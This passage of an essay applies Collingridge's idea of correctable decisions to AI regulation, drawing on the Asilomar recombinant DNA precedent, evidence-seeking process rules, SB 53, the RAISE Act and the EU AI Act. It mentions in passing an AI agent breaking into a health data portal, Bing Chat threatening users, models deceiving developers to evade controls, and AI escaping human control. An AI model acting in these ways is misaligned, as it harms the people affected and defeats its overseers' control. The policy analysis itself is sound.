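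A few objections apply even to temporary measures. A false alarm can reduce public trust, as happened with GPT-2. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. Their objection applies to temporary restrictions as much as to permanent ones, though not to spending on research.

Poor aim by itself only lowers the amount worth spending on an early measure. In the two-period model, cutting the chance of good aim from 40% to 10% reduces the most a government should pay for correctable early action from 24 to 6. The original measure, which costs 20, is then no longer worth taking, but one costing 3 would be. A measure that is more likely to worsen the danger than to reduce it is not worth taking however little it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor believe nonproliferation is such a measure, so their dispute with its supporters is mainly about whether concentrating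 powerful AI in fewer hands makes people safer.

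## Choosing measures that can be corrected

Collingridge wanted governments to respond to his dilemma by making decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong, rather than by seeking better forecasts or a stricter standard of proof. This advice counts equally against waiting for a mature theory of AI risk and against writing detailed early rules based on guesses about what AI will become.

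### Deciding without full justification

Collingridge rejected what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision is rational only if the people making it can fully justify it. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove theories true and that they make progress by finding errors in them. Collingridge thought governments should likewise look for errors in their decisions about technology. Genus and Stirling add that the demand for full justification pressures people to hide what they do not know.

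A critic who opposes any restriction on AI until a tested theory justifies it is therefore asking for something Collingridge thought nobody could have. Leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision that nobody can fully justify.

Collingridge distrusted forecasts for the same reason. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge distinguished risk from ignorance. When people face a risk, they can list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and choose the option with the best average result. Under ignorance, they cannot list all the outcomes. He thought early decisions about a technology were made in ignorance, so he would have objected to the European Commission's 2021 list of high-risk uses as well as to the probabilities in the two-period model.

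### What makes a decision easy to correct

A decision is corrigible, in Collingridge's sense, if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can remedy it quickly and cheaply.

The control cost is the expense of the remedy. When nobody can estimate it in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision is wrong. For example, a regulator that rents computing time for its tests loses less if they prove useless than one that has built its own data centre.

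Flexibility means keeping several alternatives available. An electricity system of many small plants is easier to change than one with a few very large plants, although it gives up some economies of scale. Collingridge also valued decisions that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result.

Collingridge took his preference for small steps from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that governments avoid their worst mistakes by making limited changes and letting the people affected bargain over each one. Collingridge even said that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. A developer meets most of these criteria if it offers a new model to a few thousand customers through its own computers and then to more, but hardly any if it publishes the model's weights on the first day.

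Corrigibility is usually expensive, as Collingridge admitted. Croy thinks this weakens the whole approach, because nobody can estimate the expense early. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since they did not foresee the pollution and had no means of measuring it. Someone who knows only that corrigibility is good cannot tell how much to spend on it. Croy adds that if people know nothing at all about a technology's future, they may as well choose a path at random. Urgent work, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, can also justify a less flexible approach.

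Croy concludes that developers should pursue some corrigible options, and that the case for giving up more to get them requires at least a rough forecast of how serious the mistakes would be. He is right about the forecast, but ranking measures by how easily people could undo them takes much less knowledge. A legislature doesn't need to know what AI will do in 2035 to see that it can repeal a reporting duty more easily than anyone can recall published model weights.

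### When one error is too many

If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or a published model helped someone start a pandemic, finding the mistake quickly would not undo the harm. In such cases, the only way to meet Collingridge's criteria is to avoid the step that could lead to the harm. The criteria are therefore a reason to restrict an irreversible step before anyone has proved it dangerous, provided the danger is credible.

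People may not recognise the irreversible step when they reach it. Suppose each new model is only slightly more capable than the last and each release goes well. Developers are taking small steps, as Collingridge advised, but they get no warning from this experience if the danger begins suddenly at some level of ability. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

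Restrictions can do permanent damage too. If a ban on AI research delays a medical treatment by five years, lifting the ban does not help the patients who died without the treatment.

Genus and Stirling, who admire Collingridge, doubt that small steps are enough for urgent problems, such as climate change, that require large changes. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but accept that the difficulty remains. They also complain that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could influence decisions against powerful opponents.

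That gap is serious for AI. In 1992 Collingridge described trial-and-error learning as a process in which interest groups share power and each has a veto. If AI policy worked this way, companies could block any restriction and worried groups could block any release.

### How biologists relaxed their own precautions

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They took precautions before they had a theory of the danger, and later undid most of them.

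*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a telephone call in June 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students wanted to know whether the viral DNA would reproduce in bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, rang Berg to object that the bacteria, *E. coli*, live in the human gut. Nobody had evidence that the experiment would give anyone cancer, but Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he put off that part of the work.

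Other researchers soon put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause such work until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The experiments they most feared were also the ones that could show whether the fear was justified, so if they had kept the moratorium until they understood the risk, they might never have understood it. They decided to defer some experiments and resume the rest under containment. Their guiding principles, given in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, were to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match it as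 closely as possible to the estimated risk. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium and, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts, came to regret it.

In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. They also set three levels of biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar. The middle level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

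In 1977 a meeting at Falmouth concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. But NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and then relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters served three terms on the NIH committee that oversaw the work and wrote the foreword to a later memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. Walters estimates that the precautions delayed the research by two or three years at most.

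Walters blames part of the delay on the way NIH wrote the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine notes that the guidelines allowed for amendments, but Walters says they set out no clear process for making them on time. Proposals to loosen a rule could therefore look like attempts to break it.

Even a short delay mattered to people working on serious diseases. At an earlier meeting in 1973, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would slow the fight against cancer and that scientists should accept some risk. The feared disasters did not happen, but Fredrickson argues that this should not count against the Asilomar decision because nobody there could have known they wouldn't.

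### What made the correction possible

NIH could correct its rules because research continued under them. Laboratories that followed the containment rules produced the evidence for relaxing them. A standing committee reviewed this evidence, and the NIH director could change the guidelines without asking Congress, which debated several bills but passed none.

NIH also funded much of the research and could punish people who ignored the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH's penalties affected his existing grants and made new ones harder to get for three years.

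Governments have no such leverage over AI companies, but privately funded companies can still cooperate. The NIH committee also reviewed proposals that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily.

Containment is a bigger difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal of Australia's public health system, as well as the attack on Hugging Face. AI developers also have no proven equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. A copied model works as well on a thief's computers as on the developer's, if the thief has enough of them.

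AI researchers can still borrow Asilomar's central idea of letting experiments continue under conditions that limit the damage from a mistake. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access is one example. It will be a good substitute for laboratory containment only if outsiders can check that the isolation works.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI law. They argue that a government that simply waits for evidence will get a biased selection of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can test a model for openly racist statements, for example, more easily than for subtle associations that affect how it describes people. And AI companies employ or fund many of the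 researchers.

They compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not list. The article now carries a general note about unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the argument for a high evidentiary standard is wrong.

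Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules early, since these rules can supply the missing knowledge.

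They propose fifteen evidence-seeking objectives. One is a public institute that studies AI risks. Nine concern what the developers of the most advanced models should register or document:

- the model itself, its intended behaviour and its scale
- the developer's own risk assessments, and assessments by independent outsiders
- plans for reducing risks, and reports on how people use the model after release
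- security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures

The others would make these documents available to officials and publish edited versions. They would also let courts compare a developer's practices with those of its peers, protect whistleblowers, and require incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.

Monitoring after release can find errors that a developer's own tests miss. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor describes a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

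Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions on these objectives in February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

These scores count rules, so they are a poor guide to how much a government learns. Britain met only one objective, by having the AI Security Institute, but the institute produced some of the most informative tests of 2026. The American score also leaves out state laws, and California has since passed one that covers several objectives.

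### The fear of burdens and mission creep

Companies may object that fifteen kinds of paperwork would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. This reply is weaker for a smaller company that has made no such promise and has no compliance department. Exempting small developers would help, as long as they are not building the most dangerous models.

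Some critics fear that reporting duties will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that if legislators later restrict AI, it will be because they found the evidence convincing, and that a democracy should not shield itself from information.

That reply doesn't cover every kind of growth. The NIH committee had largely finished its original job by about 1982, but it went on to review human gene therapy and held its forty-second meeting in 1990. Walters thinks this new work was valuable because the committee met in public, but critics could fairly cite the committee as a temporary body that took on a permanent role.

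The proposal to let courts compare developers' documents also does more than collect information, because a company that did less than its rivals might lose a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues want that pressure, and note that lawyers now advise companies not to write dangers down because the documents could be used against them in court. A duty to document dangers would counter this advice, but it would also affect how companies build models, so it is more than a process rule.

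### Current measures compared

Collingridge's criteria can be applied to the measures that governments and companies have adopted or discussed. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Would a mistake show quickly? | How hard is it to correct? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and transparency laws | Fairly quickly, if officials study the reports | Easy | They stop nothing by themselves |
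| EU powers over general-purpose models | Within months, in most cases | Moderately hard | Weak reach before release |
| If-then commitments | When a model nears the threshold | Very easy | The company can loosen them |
| Safety cases | Only if independent critics can see them | Easy | The developer judges its own argument |
| A long ban on development | Slowly | Hard | Forgone benefits and lost research |

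California's SB 53 does well on these criteria. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. Every year, a state agency must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. If the reports prove useless, the legislature can change or repeal the reporting requirement without undoing anything that companies have built.

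New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Lawmakers will be able to compare this deadline with the other law's longer one, although companies would prefer a single set of rules.

The European Commission has much greater powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are fairly corrigible, because the Commission can lift a restriction if new evidence shows that a model is safe. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover cases like the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

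The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents these as part of an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Officials can suspend a trial that endangers people, and companies that follow the agreed plan do not face fines. A sandbox suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a frontier model, whose most serious risks may appear before any trial begins.

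In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. The developer does not have to forecast when this will happen, which fits Collingridge's approach well. Stock exchanges use a similar idea. After the Flash Crash of 2010, which people partly blame on automated trading, exchanges introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

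An AI company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, so such commitments give outsiders little protection. OpenAI, for example, announced a revision of its safety rules just as Astra seemed to be nearing the "Critical" level, though the revision may have improved the rules. A stock exchange, by contrast, cannot easily abandon its circuit breaker during a crash.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sounds like the justificationism that Collingridge rejected, because the developer sets out to justify a decision. It would suit his approach better if independent experts looked for flaws and the developer had to revise the case as new evidence arrived. If only the developer's employees review it, it may do little more than record their confidence.

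A long ban on developing more capable models does badly on nearly every criterion. Nobody would see the discoveries the ban prevented, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years. Researchers would lose some of the evidence they need to judge whether the ban was still necessary, and enforcing it would require institutions that are hard to dismantle. The case for a ban has to be that one error in development could be irreversible. If so, preventing that error matters much more than being able to correct the ban easily.

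The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. A pause on AI could likewise be short, with a set date for answering a specific question.

### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience proposals include much of this, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. A summary of the essay divides resilience measures into four kinds: those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the technical and political capacity for defence, those that would help however AI develops, and those that would help only if it remains under human control.

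Resilience also satisfies Collingridge's criteria better than most restrictions. When thousands of hospitals and banks each improve their own security, one failure does not disable the whole system, just as with his many small power plants. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

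They disagree with supporters of restriction about whether to guard that chokepoint at all. Downes's summary of Kapoor's argument lists three signs of an "extraordinary" intervention. One is that it responds to expected harm instead of harm that has happened, as a limit on publishing dangerous weights would have to.

The disagreement depends on how much restricting dangerous models would weaken defences. Suppose that defences alone fail to stop one attack in five, and that restriction prevents half of all attacks. If the defences stayed as strong, only one in ten of the original number of attacks would succeed. But Kapoor and Narayanan believe restriction would weaken defenders by denying them good tools. If the defences then failed two times in five, the overall rate would be back to one in five and the restriction would have achieved nothing. If they failed more often, it would do harm.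 Giving vetted defenders access to restricted models could reduce this problem, though it would not help unvetted defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been slow to invest in resilience. Resilience needs action from many organisations, and rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify. They warn that governments which neglect resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. This is a version of the power problem applied to society's defences.

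### How correctable measures fail

A measure that is easy to correct can still respond too late. A law meant to give early warning should not depend on an injury, but SB 53, as signed, treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins of 2026 did not injure anyone. Some might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but that part requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

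Response time also matters. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to medium within seven months. If a safeguard takes six months to prepare and a dangerous ability arrives four months after the warning, the safeguard will be two months late even if work on it starts immediately. Governments and companies should therefore set the trigger for preparing safeguards well below the level of ability they fear, and accept some false alarms.

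Evidence is also of little use if the people who receive it cannot act on it. The AI Security Institute can test a model but has no statutory power to stop its release. At NIH, by contrast, the director who received the committee's advice could change the guidelines and withhold grants. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommends that the American government build its ability to detect AI risks, adapt policy and respond to incidents. If the government builds only its ability to detect risks, it will learn about dangers it cannot reduce.

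Temporary rules can outlive their purpose because nobody has to review them. The annual recommendations under SB 53 help, but the legislature can ignore them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests giving expert agencies more authority to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn. Agencies could do this faster than a legislature but, as Parson acknowledges, voters would have less control over them.

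An expiry date forces a decision, and it suits a pause on development because the people who want to continue the pause should have to show why. A fixed review date is safer for a restriction on publishing dangerous model weights. If that restriction expired automatically because a legislature was busy, developers could publish the weights before the legislature renewed it.
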